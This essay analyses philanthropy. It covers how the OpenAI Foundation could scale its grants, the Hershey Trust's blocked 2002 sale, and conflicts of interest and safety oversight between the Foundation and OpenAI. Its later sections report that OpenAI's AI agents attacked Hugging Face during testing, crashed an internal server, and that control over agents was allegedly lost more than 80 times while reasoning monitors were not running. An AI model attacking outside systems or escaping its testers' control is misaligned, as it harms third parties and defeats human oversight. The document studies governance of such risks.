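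The cost of hiring is not a serious obstacle. The Foundation advertised the job of head of grant operations at $246,000 to $338,000 a year. If each employee cost $500,000 a year including benefits and office space, 300 of them would cost $150 million a year, less than 0.1% of the Foundation's $190 billion in shares.

Finding 300 good people is harder. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, and the OpenAI Foundation often has to hire them away from other funders. It hired Trefethen, who knew how to run a science programme, from Coefficient Giving. As Anthropic's employees and founders start to give, their advisers will recruit from the same small group.

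### Ways to give more with fewer people

MacKenzie Scott's method is the best-known alternative to a large staff. Her advisers research charities, often without the charities knowing, and she then gives each one she chooses a single large gift to spend however it likes. She asks for little reporting, so nearly all the work comes before the payment.

In 2023 she also tried an open call. More than 6,000 groups applied, and she had the applicants score each other's proposals before an outside panel made the final selection. She then gave $640 million to 361 groups. This process moved most of the reading from her staff to the applicants, who did it without knowing whether they would receive anything.

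A donor who attaches no conditions gives up control over how the money is spent. That is fine if the donor already likes what the charity does, and the OpenAI Foundation makes its community grants this way. It would work badly for UNC, because the Foundation wants a particular set of data that other researchers can also use. A large one-off gift can also hurt the recipient, because a charity that uses it to triple its staff may have to dismiss most of them three years later.

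A foundation can also give to other grantmakers and let them choose the recipients. From 2006 Warren Buffett gave the Gates Foundation more than $40 billion in shares of his company, Berkshire Hathaway, instead of building a large foundation of his own. He required it to spend each year's gift in addition to its usual 5% of assets, so that it couldn't add his money to its endowment. The OpenAI Foundation has done something similar on a small scale, giving one of its community grants to the American Journalism Project, which funds local newsrooms across the country.

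A donor who gives through other grantmakers pays for two sets of administration and, more importantly, depends on their judgement. This matters most in a small field. If the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors all gave their AI safety money to the same few grantmakers, a project those grantmakers disliked would have nowhere else to apply.

Endowing an institute takes the fewest decisions per dollar. If the Foundation gave a research institute $1 billion, the institute could spend 5% of it, or $50 million, each year more or less for ever. But the Foundation could then report $1 billion of giving while the public got only $50 million of research that year. It would also find it hard to get the money back if the institute's work became mediocre. Funding the institute for ten years, with a review after five, would take a little more staff time but let the Foundation stop funding it.

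Purchase commitments suit products that companies could make but can't sell profitably. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to supply poor countries with vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. The target was 200 million doses a year. A company that promised to supply 15% of the target for ten years could receive 15% of the fund, or $225 million. It could charge buyers up to $3.50 a dose, and the fund added another $3.50 until the company had received its $225 million, after about 64 million doses. It then had to supply the rest of its promised doses for no more than $3.50 each.

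A purchase commitment takes a few lawyers and technical experts to write, and the donors pay only if someone delivers the product. But they have to describe the product well in advance, and they may pay for something that companies would have made anyway. Critics of the pneumococcal fund argued that the vaccines were already far along in development when the donors launched it.

Prizes also pay only for results, but competitors have to fund their own work until then, which favours large companies. Prizes can also be very slow. In 2014 a British charity offered an £8 million prize for a quick test that would help doctors avoid unnecessary antibiotics, and it did not find a winner until 2024.

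The OpenAI Foundation seems to want some of this leverage. Its advertisement for a Program Director, Catalytic Deployment, describes a small team that will make very large investments in civil society.

### Can the recipients use the money?

Cash transfers are the usual answer to the worry that good projects will run out. GiveDirectly could in principle use $1 billion to give $1,000 each to about 800,000 families, if 80% of the money reached them. But it has delivered only about $1 billion in its history. Before each payment, its workers need permission from local authorities, a list of households, proof of who lives in them and a way to send money to their phones. A donor who wanted GiveDirectly to distribute $1 billion in one year would have to pay for much of that preparation a year or more ahead.

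The local economy appears to be less of a limit. In a trial across 653 Kenyan villages, GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,000 poor households. Economists led by Dennis Egger found that the transfers equalled about 15% of the local economy at their peak but raised prices by only about 0.1%. Supervision is a bigger problem. In 2023 GiveDirectly disclosed that some of its staff had helped steal about $900,000 meant for families in the Democratic Republic of Congo. That was a tiny part of its spending, but fast growth in places where the police and courts are weak makes this kind of theft more likely.

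GiveWell directs roughly $400 million a year to the health charities it recommends, so an extra $1 billion a year would multiply that by 3.5. By Open Philanthropy's estimate, this would raise the cost of saving a life by about 60%, to around $8,000, which is still good value. However, the charities would need time to hire health workers and order nets and medicines, and GiveWell would have to study many more programmes. In 2021, GiveWell expected to keep about $110 million for later years because it thought it would find better uses for the money in future.

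Medical research can absorb much more money. The US National Institutes of Health has a budget of about $48 billion a year, so another $1 billion would add only about 2%. Universities already have laboratories, trained scientists and grant offices, which probably explains how Trefethen could be finalising more than $100 million in Alzheimer's grants within weeks of his appointment.

AI safety is the hardest case, because at most a few thousand people have the skills, and AI companies pay them very well. Suppose independent safety groups spend $300 million a year now and can grow by 50% a year without hiring badly. They would spend about $450 million next year, $675 million the year after and $1 billion in the third. Even if no other donor gave them anything, they would need between six and seven years to spend $12.5 billion, which is half of the Foundation's commitment.

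Both starting figures are guesses, but the first has little effect on the result, since starting with a $600 million field would save less than two years. Faster growth helps more, so a safety programme should probably spend heavily on training researchers and supporting new groups. Buying computing power for existing researchers would also use large sums without many new people.

Biosecurity lies in between. Zaremba plans to fund protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and better detection of outbreaks. Research in these areas faces the same shortage of specialists, but buying equipment can use a lot of money quickly. If a reusable respirator costs $40, a stockpile of 50 million would cost $2 billion, twice what the Foundation has approved for everything since the spring. A purchase commitment would work well here, though someone would have to store the respirators and plan how to distribute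 them.

### Is the Foundation slow?

Critics such as Manheim compare the Foundation's grants with its wealth, and by that measure even $1 billion is small. Defenders such as Häberli compare the grants with the Foundation's age and staff size.

The critics are right about the first five months, because the board could have looked for programme heads during 2025, while OpenAI was still negotiating the recapitalisation. Once Trefethen and Zaremba arrived, they had more than $230 million of grants nearly ready by June, so the lack of senior staff was probably the main cause of the delay.

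Since then the Foundation has moved quickly for an organisation of its size, and its inexperience now raises doubts about the quality of the grants it has approved. It agreed to $1 billion of grants while still hiring people to track them. Trefethen expects some of the Alzheimer's experiments to fail, which is normal in science. But nobody will know for several years whether the Foundation chose well. A system for checking the grants is easier to build before there are hundreds of them.

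Zaremba's own example favours careful organisation over large sums. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* that he is using the epidemiologist William Foege's memoir of the campaign against smallpox as a guidebook. The campaign cost about $300 million at the prices of the time and succeeded after health workers learned to find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it, instead of trying to vaccinate everyone.

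The difficulty of giving well is a weaker excuse for staying at this level. The Foundation would need few staff to fund GiveWell's charities, cash transfers and stockpiles of equipment, which together could absorb several billion dollars a year after some preparation. It doesn't use these options mainly because it wants most of its grants to involve AI. That leaves it with fewer recipients, many of them new and short of staff, and means some grants may help OpenAI as well as the public.

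## How the Hershey Trust became bound to one company

The Hershey Trust in Pennsylvania has taken in more money than it has spent for most of its history, because its founder meant it to pay for only one school. Its wealth comes mainly from the chocolate maker it controls, the Hershey Company. In 2002 its trustees tried to sell the company, and the state's attorney general went to court to stop them.

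### A chocolate company for orphans

Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine, who had no children, founded a boarding school for orphan boys in 1909 in the town he had built around his factory. In 1918, three years after Catherine died, he gave the school's trust nearly everything he owned, including company shares worth $60 million. The public learned of the gift five years later. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) tells this history and gives the fullest account of the attempted sale.

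The Trust now owns 28% of the company and casts 79% of the votes, according to Hershey's 2026 proxy statement. As at Novo Nordisk, the extra votes come from a class of stock with ten votes a share. Hershey needs the Trust's approval before it issues shares or takes any other action that would end the Trust's voting majority.

Tiarsmith's *In 1918, Milton Hershey Quietly Put About $60 Million In Stock* (2026) puts the Trust's assets at $23.6 billion. Its Hershey shares were worth about $11.8 billion at the end of March, according to Blarkad's *Hershey Trust Co* (2026), a copy of a securities filing. The table compares these figures with earlier ones from Klick and Sitkoff and from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *No candy-coating lack of charity at Hershey School* (2016).

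| Year | Trust's assets | Hershey shares | Hershey's part of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2002 | $5.8 billion | $3.3 billion | 57% |
| 2005 | $8.8 billion | $4.7 billion | 54% |
| 2016 | $12.5 billion | $6.8 billion | 54% |
| 2026 | $23.6 billion | $11.8 billion | 50% |

The Hershey Trust Company is the trustee, and the school's managers come from its board, so the same small group invests the money, votes the shares and runs the school. The Trust counts as a supporting organisation, so the 5% payout rule and the limit on owning a business don't apply to it. Congress seems to have created that exemption partly for the Hershey Trust.

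The arrangement also made Hershey's managers cautious, because they knew that orphans depended on the company's dividends. After the Second World War, Milton Hershey's successor was so worried about cocoa prices that he rationed chocolate to customers and built silos to store beans instead of adding factories. Klick and Sitkoff think this caution is partly why Hershey is still much smaller abroad than rivals such as Mars and Nestlé.

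### The attempted sale

By 2002, after technology shares had collapsed and the energy company Enron had gone bankrupt, the trustees worried about having most of the Trust's money in one company. The attorney general's office had reportedly urged them to diversify in December 2001. The Hershey deed gave them full power over investments and did not require them to keep the shares, whereas Wellcome's trustees had needed a court's permission to sell. The Hershey trustees rejected a plan for the company to buy back some of the stock and decided to sell the whole controlling stake.

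The Wall Street Journal reported the planned sale on 25 July 2002, and Hershey's shares rose that day from $62.50 to $78.30. Town residents, former pupils and former trustees campaigned to "Derail the Sale". Mike Fisher, the attorney general, was running for governor that November. He came out against the sale, as did his opponent.

In August, Fisher asked the Orphans' Court, the local court that oversees trusts, to block any sale until it had ruled on the plan. At the hearing on 3 September, Richard Zimmerman, a former Hershey chief executive, predicted that a buyer would cut duplicated jobs and close older plants, probably starting with the main factory. The trustees' investment adviser testified that the Trust's portfolio was twice as risky as a typical university's. He or she admitted, however, that the portfolio had always earned enough to run the school.

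The judge granted the injunction the next day. In his written opinion, he called the sale "excessive and unnecessary for any foreseeable needs of the Trust". He saw little need to protect the Trust's wealth because the Trust was so rich compared with its one school.

Bids were due on 14 September, ten days after the injunction. Wrigley, the chewing gum company, offered $12.5 billion in cash and stock, about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury jointly offered $10.5 billion, about $75 a share. The judge had therefore ruled on likely job losses before he could know what the highest bidder would promise.

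On 17 September the trustees argued for ten hours in a hotel, and just before midnight they voted ten to seven to reject every bid. Their chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at home. An appeal court upheld the injunction the next day. A former town supervisor told The New York Times that the town's "cash cow" was safe.

In November, a week after losing the election by almost ten points, Fisher announced that ten trustees would leave, including all seven who had voted to go on with the sale. Four new trustees, all from central Pennsylvania, replaced them.

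Pennsylvania also changed its law that month, and charity trustees must now consider the local economy when they invest. If a founder gave the charity control of a listed company, the trustees must tell the attorney general and the company's Pennsylvania employees before selling that control. If the attorney general objects, the trustees need "clear and convincing evidence" that the sale is necessary to keep the company viable and prevent a serious loss of trust assets, or to avoid harm to the charity's purpose. A general wish to diversify would probably not meet that standard.

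### What the failed sale cost

Klick and Sitkoff used an event study, a standard method for measuring how news affects a share price. They estimated how Hershey's shares normally moved with the market, then calculated:

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement that day

On the day the news broke, the abnormal return was 25.5%. On the day after the trustees gave up, it was almost −12%.

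A company's shares sometimes jump for no clear reason, so the two professors checked how unusual Hershey's moves were. They measured abnormal returns on 600 random days from the three years before and after the sale attempt, and on random days for six competitors. They then scored each return by dividing it by the size of that company's usual daily movements. The highest score for any competitor was 8.9, while Hershey's two days scored 21.3 and 9.8. The 4% fall on the day of the injunction was less clearly unusual, and in one of the checks it could have been chance.

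The professors calculated from the 25.5% gain that blocking the sale cost all shareholders about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the Trust. These figures look too high because the professors applied the percentage to the company's value after the jump, $10.7 billion, instead of its lower value before. Correcting this gives a total of about $2.2 billion, with about $700 million for the Trust. Wrigley's bid was $26.50 a share above the price before the news, which suggests a larger loss of about $1.2 billion for the Trust. The professors are wary of using the bid because Wrigley's managers may have been willing to overpay.

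Klick and Sitkoff attribute the loss to weak supervision by the trustees, who had enough votes to make the company do better. This explanation is less certain than their measurement of the loss. Shares usually rise when a buyer may appear, even at well-run companies, and Glaxo paid 52% above the market price for Wellcome. Klick and Sitkoff reply that the reason for the rise doesn't matter, because the trustees could have collected the money for the school either way. Their reply is a good argument that keeping the company was expensive, but weak evidence that the trustees had supervised it badly.

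### Local jobs and the founder's wishes

Some of the shareholders' gain would probably have come from the workers. The judge expected a buyer to recover the high price by cutting jobs. Fisher argued that trustees could not use a charity to harm the public, which he called the real beneficiary of every charitable trust.

Residents cared about more than wages. August Memmi, a township supervisor, told the business magazine Florida Trend that people there had parents and grandparents who worked for Milton Hershey. "If Hershey goes away, we lose that identity," he said. Opponents of the sale thought Milton Hershey would have agreed with them, and pointed out that his deed gave local orphans priority in admission to the school.

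However, the deed reserved the Trust's income for the school, and the preference for local orphans only determined which children were admitted first. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* adds that Hershey himself considered selling the company more than once.

Klick and Sitkoff compare the Trust's loss with the number of Hershey employees it was meant to protect. Their $850 million estimate comes to about $62,000 per employee, and the corrected figure to about $51,000. They suggest that the Trust could have sold the company, given the whole gain to the town and still had a safer portfolio. But the trustees would have needed a court's permission to give the town money, and a single payment may not make up for a lost career.

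Even though the trust kept control, Hershey announced in 2007 that it would close a third of its assembly lines, cut 1,500 jobs and build a factory in Mexico.

The state had good reason to care about jobs, and it could have made Wrigley's promise a binding condition of the sale. Protecting those jobs at the expense of a charity for poor children is harder to justify. The children who might have gained places at the school had no say, while Fisher was asking the workers for their votes.

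### More income than one school could use

Under the deed, the trustees may spend only the Trust's income, such as dividends, interest and rent, and must keep the rest of its assets for ever. According to Spotlight PA (2021), a Pennsylvania news organisation, the assets they could not spend were worth $16 billion, about as much as the University of Pennsylvania's endowment.

Even the income has usually been more than the school needed. In 1934, the magazine Fortune noted an "embarrassingly large surplus," according to the journalists Fernandez and Keith (2021) in *America's richest school serves low-income kids*. A charity in this position can ask a court to apply cy pres, a doctrine that lets judges change the terms of a gift while staying as close as possible to the donor's intentions. Traditionally, the original purpose had to be impossible, impractical or illegal. Some newer legal codes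 also allow a change when spending everything on the original purpose would be wasteful.

Pennsylvania's courts have ruled differently on whether the Trust can spend money beyond its school. In 1963 they let it use $50 million for a hospital in Hershey, run by Pennsylvania State University. In 1999 a judge refused the trustees' request to spend $25 million a year on a research and teaching institute, finding that the Hersheys wanted the Trust to care for "as many children at the School as the income will permit". The same judge blocked the sale three years later, partly because the school already had enough money.

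The trustees could have spent more without going back to court. A 1998 state law lets charities redefine their income as 2% to 7% of their assets. One board member testified in 1999 that the trustees had chosen 3%, but they never adopted the policy. Fernandez and Keith calculated that the 3% policy would have given the school another $166 million in 2019. At roughly $90,000 per pupil, that would support about 1,800 more children, nearly doubling enrollment, once the school had buildings and staff for them. Over 20 years the school spent an average of 2.2% of the Trust's wealth a year.

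The school's spokesperson, Lisa Scullin, replied that the school was constantly growing and seeking to help more children. She said that the deed requires the money to last for ever, which calls for prudent management, and that a school with one source of income needs a reserve. Enrolment doubled between 1999 and 2019, to about 2,100, but the endowment nearly quadrupled.

The largest change came under pressure from a later attorney general, Josh Shapiro, who made the unspent income a priority when he took office in 2017. In 2020 a court let the Trust spend $350 million on six preschools, which could open outside the Hershey area and would cost about $55 million a year to run. It also allowed an emergency reserve of almost $900 million, enough to run the school for 2.7 years, while most charities keep a year's costs or less. The preschools are now opening, including the first in Lancaster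 County in July 2026, according to Milton Hershey School's *Catherine Hershey Schools for Early Learning Opens First Lancaster County Center* (2026).

The Trust's other investments, worth nearly $12 billion, could probably pay for the school and preschools, which would cost about $260 million a year, assuming 2,300 pupils at the 2021 cost. At a 3% annual return, those investments would bring in about $350 million. The current pupils would therefore be fairly safe even if Hershey failed. Its failure would most hurt the children the Trust could afford to help but does not.

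### Trustees on both boards

Former pupils had accused the trustees of conflicts of interest years before the sale, and Fisher reached an agreement with them over the complaints in the same week that he opposed the sale. In 2006 the state's supreme court ruled that the alumni association had no right to sue the trustees, which left supervision mostly to the attorney general.

Attorneys general investigated the charity twice in the decade before 2021, and both cases led to settlements and reforms, according to Fernandez and Keith. At that time board members received at least $110,000 a year. Directors of the trust company now have term limits. In April 2021 Robert Heist, a former chairman who was still on the board, sued for financial records that he said officials had withheld for more than a year. The school called his requests "a fishing expedition".

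The boards have since moved closer together. In August 2025 Hershey separated the jobs of chairman and chief executive, and Maria Kraus, who chairs the trust company and the school, now chairs the chocolate company too. The company paid her about $335,000 for 2025. Two other trustees sit on the company's eleven-member board. Hershey expects its outside directors to own company shares worth five times their basic yearly fee, or $525,000, within about five years. Trustees who might vote to sell the Trust's shares can therefore own the same stock themselves.

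The overlap is reasonable in one respect, since a controlling owner needs to know what its company is doing, and Klick and Sitkoff complained that the trustees had demanded too little. But closer supervision can't remove the risks of the chocolate business. Hershey's adjusted earnings per share fell by about a third in 2025, largely because of cocoa costs. Over the three years to December 2025, its shareholders lost 15%, including dividends, while investors in the S&P 500 gained 82.5%. Hershey still did better than most of its peers, whose median loss was 29%.

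The trustees could reduce this risk without giving up control. Their high-vote shares keep their extra votes as long as the Trust owns at least 15% of the company and more than half of that class. Based on the share count in Hershey's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026), the Trust could sell shares worth about $5.5 billion at the March price, nearly half its holding, and still cast about 64% of the votes. The 2002 law would probably not require the trustees to prove that such a sale was necessary, because the law applies to sales that give up control.

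### How the OpenAI Foundation's position differs

The town, the courts and the legislature bound the Hershey Trust to the Hershey company because they feared what a new owner would do. Milton Hershey's deed had not required the Trust to keep the company. The OpenAI Foundation can sell its ordinary shares without giving OpenAI a new owner, so employees and state officials would have less reason to resist a sale.

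The Foundation still has to deal with elected attorneys general in California and Delaware. Fisher's office encouraged the Hershey trustees to diversify, then fought them publicly when the sale became unpopular. Shapiro's record is more encouraging, since his pressure led to preschools for children the Trust would not otherwise have reached. Both men responded to public opinion, which helped the charity's beneficiaries when the public wanted more spending but hurt them when it wanted the Trust to keep the company. The Foundation's directors would be wise to get both states' views on any large sale in writing before announcing it.

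A charity that exists to benefit all of humanity is also unlikely to need a court's permission to fund something new, and no judge could sensibly rule that it already had enough money. But a broad mission makes low spending harder to challenge. The judge in 1999 could compare the Trust's income with the number of pupils, while the OpenAI Foundation's directors could defend almost any level of spending as a benefit to humanity. Critics have complained for decades about the Hershey school, which spends about 2.2% of its endowment a year, a much higher rate than the OpenAI Foundation has reached so far.

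## Conflicts of interest at OpenAI and Anthropic

The OpenAI Foundation gives money to charity and controls OpenAI, the company its money comes from. It is supposed to stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model, but a delay could lower OpenAI's share price and therefore the Foundation's wealth. A 10% fall would reduce its $190 billion stake by $19 billion, or 19 years of grants at $1 billion a year.

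That comparison overstates the harm to grantees. After the fall, the Foundation would still have $171 billion, enough to give $1 billion a year for 171 years even if the shares never rose again. Directors who only wanted to maintain the present grants could quite easily accept a costly delay. The conflict is stronger for directors who judge themselves by the size of the endowment or plan to give away tens of billions a year.

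### When a higher share price doesn't help the public

Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, argues that commercial success supports charity because a more valuable company gives the Foundation more to spend. His argument holds for most business decisions. If OpenAI makes ChatGPT more useful or finds cheaper computing, its shareholders gain, including the Foundation.

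Suppose delaying a model by three months would cut OpenAI's value by 3% as customers moved to a rival. At the $852 billion valuation, shareholders would lose about $26 billion, including $5.7 billion for the Foundation. Most of the people the delay protected would own no OpenAI shares. Accidents also hurt shareholders, because they can lead to lawsuits and bans, so even a board that cared only about money would delay some releases. But it would probably delay too few, since a company rarely pays for all the harm an accident does.

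Regulation can also set OpenAI's financial interests against the public benefit. A rule that binds every AI company equally puts OpenAI at little disadvantage to its rivals, and OpenAI has supported some such rules. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it asked California's governor to add shutdown controls and independent audits to the state's AI safety law, according to the critics' *OpenAI Report Card*. A harder test would be whether OpenAI supports a rule that hurts it more than its competitors, such as a long pause in testing for any company whose models had escaped.

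The Foundation's interest in selling shares conflicts more directly with the company's interests, because a large sale could worry investors and leave less demand for new shares issued by OpenAI.

The warrant adds a reason to take risks, because it pays nothing unless the share price rises more than tenfold. For example, the company might have to choose between a safe plan that will raise the price fivefold and a gamble with a 10% chance of a twentyfold rise and a 90% chance of a twofold rise. The gamble averages 3.8 times today's price, so it is worse for ordinary shares. But the warrant can pay out only under the gamble, which gives it a 10% chance of paying a great deal.

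### The safeguards agreed in 2025

California and Delaware accepted OpenAI's recapitalisation only after the company agreed to safeguards against these conflicts. The strongest is a charter rule that OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not the financial interests of stockholders.

The Foundation is a stockholder too, so directors deciding on the delay in the example above should give no weight to its $5.7 billion loss. The ban on considering stockholders' finances seems to rule out even the argument that a richer Foundation can do more for the mission. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that OpenAI removed "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor she interviewed, thinks this matters little because the Foundation can still veto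 safety decisions.

The rule is narrow. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety or security issue. Choosing grants and selling shares almost certainly fall outside the rule, so directors may weigh the company's interests in those decisions as far as their ordinary duties allow.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) enforces the rule. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, it oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety actions. The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all of the company's board meetings and must receive whatever safety information the directors receive.

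Both states also required more separation between the two boards. By late October 2026, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the SSC's chair, had to be off the company's board. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. Anyone who sits on both boards must take yearly training on the duties they owe to each. OpenAI must lend the Foundation staff for free, and these could include people to help the SSC.

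### The boards after one year

In early September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the SSC. Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has invested in several of its partners and suppliers.
- Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models.
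- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a large OpenAI customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
- David Vélez and Robin Vince run Nubank and the bank BNY, which are both customers.

These ties vary in strength. Vince's bank pays OpenAI for a service, which gives him little personal reason to want a higher OpenAI share price. A director who owns part of a supplier can gain personally when OpenAI signs a contract with it.

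The *OpenAI Report Card* gives the example of Cerebras, an AI chipmaker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all own shares in Cerebras. The critics also put Altman's stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI at more than $2 billion, including about $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion. Lia Russell reported in The Sacramento Bee that EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition of nonprofits that campaigned over the restructuring, called the Cerebras deal self-dealing and asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate.

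Cerebras may have offered the best chips for the price, so owning shares in it doesn't prove that OpenAI got a bad deal. The Foundation needs to know whether people without a stake in Cerebras scrutinized the terms. If OpenAI overpaid by 5%, it lost $1 billion, and about $220 million of that fell on the Foundation.

The Foundation appointed its second separate director, Paul Christiano, on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. He led alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI until 2021, and he advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also joined the SSC and can attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The OpenAI Foundation says that in his government job he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of AI models.

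Christiano seems willing to criticise the company. When he joined, he wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He has said he owns no OpenAI shares. But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards, and they can outvote him and Kolter on everything the full board decides.

Christiano's appointment may not satisfy the exact wording of the California agreement, which calls for "at least one current" director besides the SSC's chair to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means already in office in October 2025, one of the directors on both boards should have left the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice required only two directors with no company seat, and even the *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment met the minimum.

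### What the Safety and Security Committee has done

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the SSC had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed. It had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review, and he said that nobody at OpenAI had resisted. His testimony is the best evidence that the safeguards work, because he gave it under oath and each delay could have cost the company money. But nobody has published which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A two-day delay would be much weaker evidence of the committee's independence than a two-month one.

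The attack on Hugging Face tested the committee's oversight of a model before its release. Not For Private Gain's account shows that OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's security staff linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to a test and advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. It later acknowledged that its systems for monitoring models' reasoning had not been running on those tests. OpenAI has said that the SSC will oversee its investigation, but has not said whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings.

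The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them. At the same trial, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. The company does do the daily safety work, and a charity doesn't need its own research laboratory to supervise one. But Taylor's description is worrying if it means the company is also responsible for safety, because the two states left the final say with the Foundation.

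OpenAI has also slowed down when doing so was expensive. In August it paused some training and testing of its Astra model, which it thought might have dangerous hacking abilities, until it could move the work to more secure systems. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The pause shows that the company will accept some delay, but it came after a public scandal and is little evidence of how the SSC would act against the company's wishes.

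The testimony came from Musk v. Altman, in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, challenged its restructuring and sought $134 billion in damages. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May, according to Gioino. The verdict left the new structure in place but did not settle whether nine people can faithfully serve both boards, which is mainly a question for the attorneys general.

OpenAI also promised to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards its mission. It had published none by September and doesn't appear to have published one by early December, more than 13 months after the recapitalisation. The memorandum doesn't set a date for the first report, so OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of the year. Meanwhile, the public must judge the SSC largely by what Kolter said in court.

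### California as both supervisor and opponent

In November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, and he also named the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). His office also supervises the Foundation's charitable assets. A year earlier, he had said that OpenAI's concessions would ensure that those assets served their intended purpose (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

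The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and of putting growth ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If that count is right, the SSC either did not know about many of these failures or did not secure changes that would have prevented the July attack.

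California's complaint against the Foundation also quotes a warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and attributes it to current and former OpenAI employees. The sentence matches one that Christiano published when he joined the Foundation's board.

Bonta's two roles are compatible in principle. The Foundation exists to make sure AI benefits humanity, so a court order requiring it to supervise OpenAI better would also enforce its charitable purpose. The memorandum reserved the state's rights in other cases, so he did not break it by suing.

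A fine in Bonta's case against OpenAI could reduce the money available for charity. If a court fined the company $1 billion, the Foundation would bear about $220 million of it through its shares. If the Foundation had to pay the fine itself, charity would lose the whole $1 billion. Bonta could avoid most of this loss by seeking penalties from the company and only changes in conduct from the Foundation. The case may also make his regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders less useful, since people rarely speak freely to an official who is suing them.

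### Who benefits from the grants

A grant can benefit the company even when the recipient does good work. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain points out that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be paying for their partnerships with company money. If OpenAI would otherwise have paid for its own partnership, the Foundation's grant saved the company that cost. The Foundation gets back only about 22 cents of each dollar saved, through its shares, and the rest goes to Microsoft, employees and other investors.

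The Foundation argues that helping workers is part of its mission, and Not For Private Gain agrees that its grant areas fit that mission. Whether the grant added anything depends on what the company would have paid without it, which outsiders can't observe. It would help if the Foundation refused to pay for anything that OpenAI's competitors fund from their own budgets.

The same problem arises with AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation plans to support independent testing of AI models, in a programme run by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. Companies ought to pay for some of this testing as a cost of doing business. A tester who depends on the Foundation may also hesitate to publish a result that hurts OpenAI, since it would reduce the Foundation's wealth. The Foundation would weaken this pressure if it let outside experts choose the testers and funded each tester for several years at a time.

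The Foundation has funded at least one of its critics. PICO California, a network of faith and community groups that belongs to EyesOnOpenAI, received $450,000 in the December 2025 round of grants. PICO's director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the grant carried no restrictions on advocacy beyond the standard rules for charities. He said PICO would stay in the coalition and keep urging the Foundation to give more.

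This is good evidence that the Foundation did not demand silence from that group. It is weaker evidence about the other 207 recipients, because a charity that had toned down its criticism would be unlikely to tell a reporter. OpenAI has also treated some critics harshly. During the Musk case, it subpoenaed the internal communications of several nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation, another member of the coalition. OpenAI was looking for ties to Musk, but some of the nonprofits saw the subpoenas as intimidation. A charity that hopes for a grant might reasonably wonder whether criticising OpenAI would lead to a subpoena.

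Academic researchers face a similar choice. In late 2025 OpenAI offered $2 million for research on the harms of AI, and some critics called it "grantwashing". They worried that small grants would give researchers a conflict of interest without paying for work on the largest risks. Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, told the Chronicle that the whole Foundation was "a glorified corporate social responsibility program".

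The Foundation's grants, particularly the $100 million for using AI in health, could also bring OpenAI customers. There is no public evidence that the Foundation requires recipients to buy OpenAI's products. Even if recipients spent a tenth of the health money on them, the $10 million would be 0.02% of OpenAI's annualised revenue. OpenAI would benefit more if hospitals and charities built their work around its models. The Foundation could prevent this by stating in its published grant terms that recipients may choose any supplier.

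### Whose shares would the government get?

OpenAI has proposed that AI companies give the US government a 5% stake. This would cost the Foundation about $9.5 billion if OpenAI issued new shares, but $43 billion if the Foundation provided the whole stake from its own shares. In the second case, the Foundation's stake would drop from 22.3% to 17.3%, and the other shareholders would save $33 billion.

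There is no evidence that OpenAI plans to use the Foundation's shares. Not For Private Gain raised the possibility because it would give OpenAI an advantage over its competitors, whose investors would have to accept dilution. Directors who sit on both boards would have to choose between two groups to whom they owe duties. The rule that makes them ignore stockholders' interests probably would not apply, because this isn't obviously a safety decision.

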